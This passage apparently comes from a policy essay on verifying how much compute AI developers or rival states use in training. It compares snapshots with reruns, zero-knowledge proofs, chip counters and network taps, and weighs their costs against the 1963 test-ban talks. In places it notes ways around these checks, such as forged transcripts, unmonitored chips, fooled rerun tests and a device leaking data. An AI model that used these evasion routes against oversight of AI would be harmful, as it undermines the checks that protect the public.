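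These chips would also take years to replace older ones in frontier development. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use. If manufacturers started in late 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Replacing the network card in existing machines would be faster, but an attacker might find an added part easier to disconnect.

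### Whether a FLOP total is enough

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims for a system that governments could fit to existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Network taps would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and send only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector would later pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the matching traffic to an isolated room inside its own data centre, where each side has a computer that it trusts. Both computers would rerun the AI work that supposedly produced the traffic, and no result would leave the room unless the two computers agreed. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips,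 because they would share only simple optical parts, such as glass fibre splitters, which both could inspect.

Cankaya expects a model's total training FLOP to be too coarse a measure for an agreement between rivals. Such an agreement might allow countries to run only approved models, forbid certain uses, or require AI systems to reason in a form that people can read. A correct FLOP total can't show whether a country has followed any of these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, but asks readers of the draft whether this is "trying too much".

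The argument is convincing for those rules, but much less so for a law whose duties begin at a fixed amount of compute, because the inspector then needs to know the total. The proposed system may also be weaker on training than on use. The taps would not normally record traffic between the chips, because that would be expensive, and a training run may send little data to the outside. To measure training compute, inspectors would probably need the optional memory checks in the draft or a full compute account.

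### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates both Shavit's kind of proof and on-chip counting as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. His taxonomy appeared two months before the zero-knowledge architecture and has no separate entry for zero-knowledge proofs. The architecture would probably get the same rating, because its central proof has not yet been demonstrated.

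| Method | What it could show about a compute figure | What it leaves open | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and partial reruns | Whether the declared run explains what inspected chips held | Forged transcripts and unmonitored chips | Early rerun tests, which researchers have fooled | Requires R&D |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a declared run stayed below a stated total | Runs elsewhere, mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning | A design and some measurements of added cost | No separate entry |
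| Operation-counting chips | How many operations each chip performed | Which operations count, and work on older chips | Poorly protected counters on current chips | Requires R&D |
| Network taps with reruns | What work the sampled traffic came from | Training that sends out little traffic | A draft design based on available parts | No separate entry |

Physical inspection of data centres is the only verification method that Ansari rates as "currently deployable".

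### Assurance and secrecy in the 1963 test-ban talks

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, to investigate tremors that might have been underground nuclear tests. The Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy and offered no more than three. The two sides never agreed on a number. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that left underground tests legal but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

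If 70 tremors a year had looked suspicious, three inspections would have covered only 4% of them, and seven only 10%. But every visit would have brought foreign experts to another possibly sensitive site, so the Soviet Union saw a risk in each one.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this conflict, since a hundred proofs reveal hardly more than one. They wouldn't remove it, because somebody still has to install and guard the auditor's equipment inside the data centre. Cankaya notes that a malicious device could leak one bit with each deliberate failure, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

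Precise checks also produce false alarms. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 unnoticed hardware errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each of which looks just like deliberate tampering. The parties need to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches before the first one occurs, because treating every error as cheating would soon wreck the agreement and excusing them all would make cheating easy.

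Shavit also argues from arms control that the strictest possible verification may make countries less likely to comply. As in the 1963 compromise, countries could start with a limit that both sides can already check. For AI, that might mean limiting only runs that need a data centre large enough for satellites to spot. However, both countries went on testing underground for decades after the 1963 compromise, and AI developers could similarly move their work into runs just below the limit.

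### When such proof is worth demanding

In Shavit's scheme, the number of chips to inspect rises as the limit falls. If about 232 inspectors could enforce a worldwide limit of 10^25 FLOP, a limit of 10^26 would take about 23 and a limit of 10^24 about 2,300. At $10,000 per inspector per week for 40 weeks a year, inspections would cost roughly $9 million a year for a limit of 10^26, $93 million for 10^25 and $930 million for 10^24. For a treaty limit as low as 10^24, controlling who can own a cluster is probably more practical than proving what every chip has done.

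The harm a false figure could cause matters as much as the size of the training run. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million and technical proof adds 5%, the proof costs $3.5 million. If ordinary checks leave a 5% chance that a false figure goes unnoticed and the proof cuts this to 1%, an unnoticed false figure would have to cause more than $87.5 million of harm for the proof to pay for itself.

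Few declarations under domestic law would meet that test. A regulator can demand documents, question employees and get bills from cloud companies, and even the full audit, estimated earlier at $160,000, would cost far less than technical proof. A national regulator should probably consider technical proof only when training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the developer owns its data centres, and a false figure would free a dangerous model from safety duties.

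When the parties are rival states, a hidden training run could plausibly cost far more than $87.5 million, and a state's ordinary records are weak evidence if it controls everyone who keeps them. In that case, technical proof could be worth demanding for runs of about 10^25 FLOP or more, once a working method exists.

Commitments take few enough resources that a regulator could require them now. It could ask every developer to hash its training transcript during any run expected to exceed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and to keep the records behind the hashes. One copy of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies would need 81 terabytes, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider modest for the size of cluster used to train it. A developer could still commit to a false transcript, but it would have to invent one during training, before it knew which parts inspectors would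 ask for or what tests they would have by the time they inspected it.
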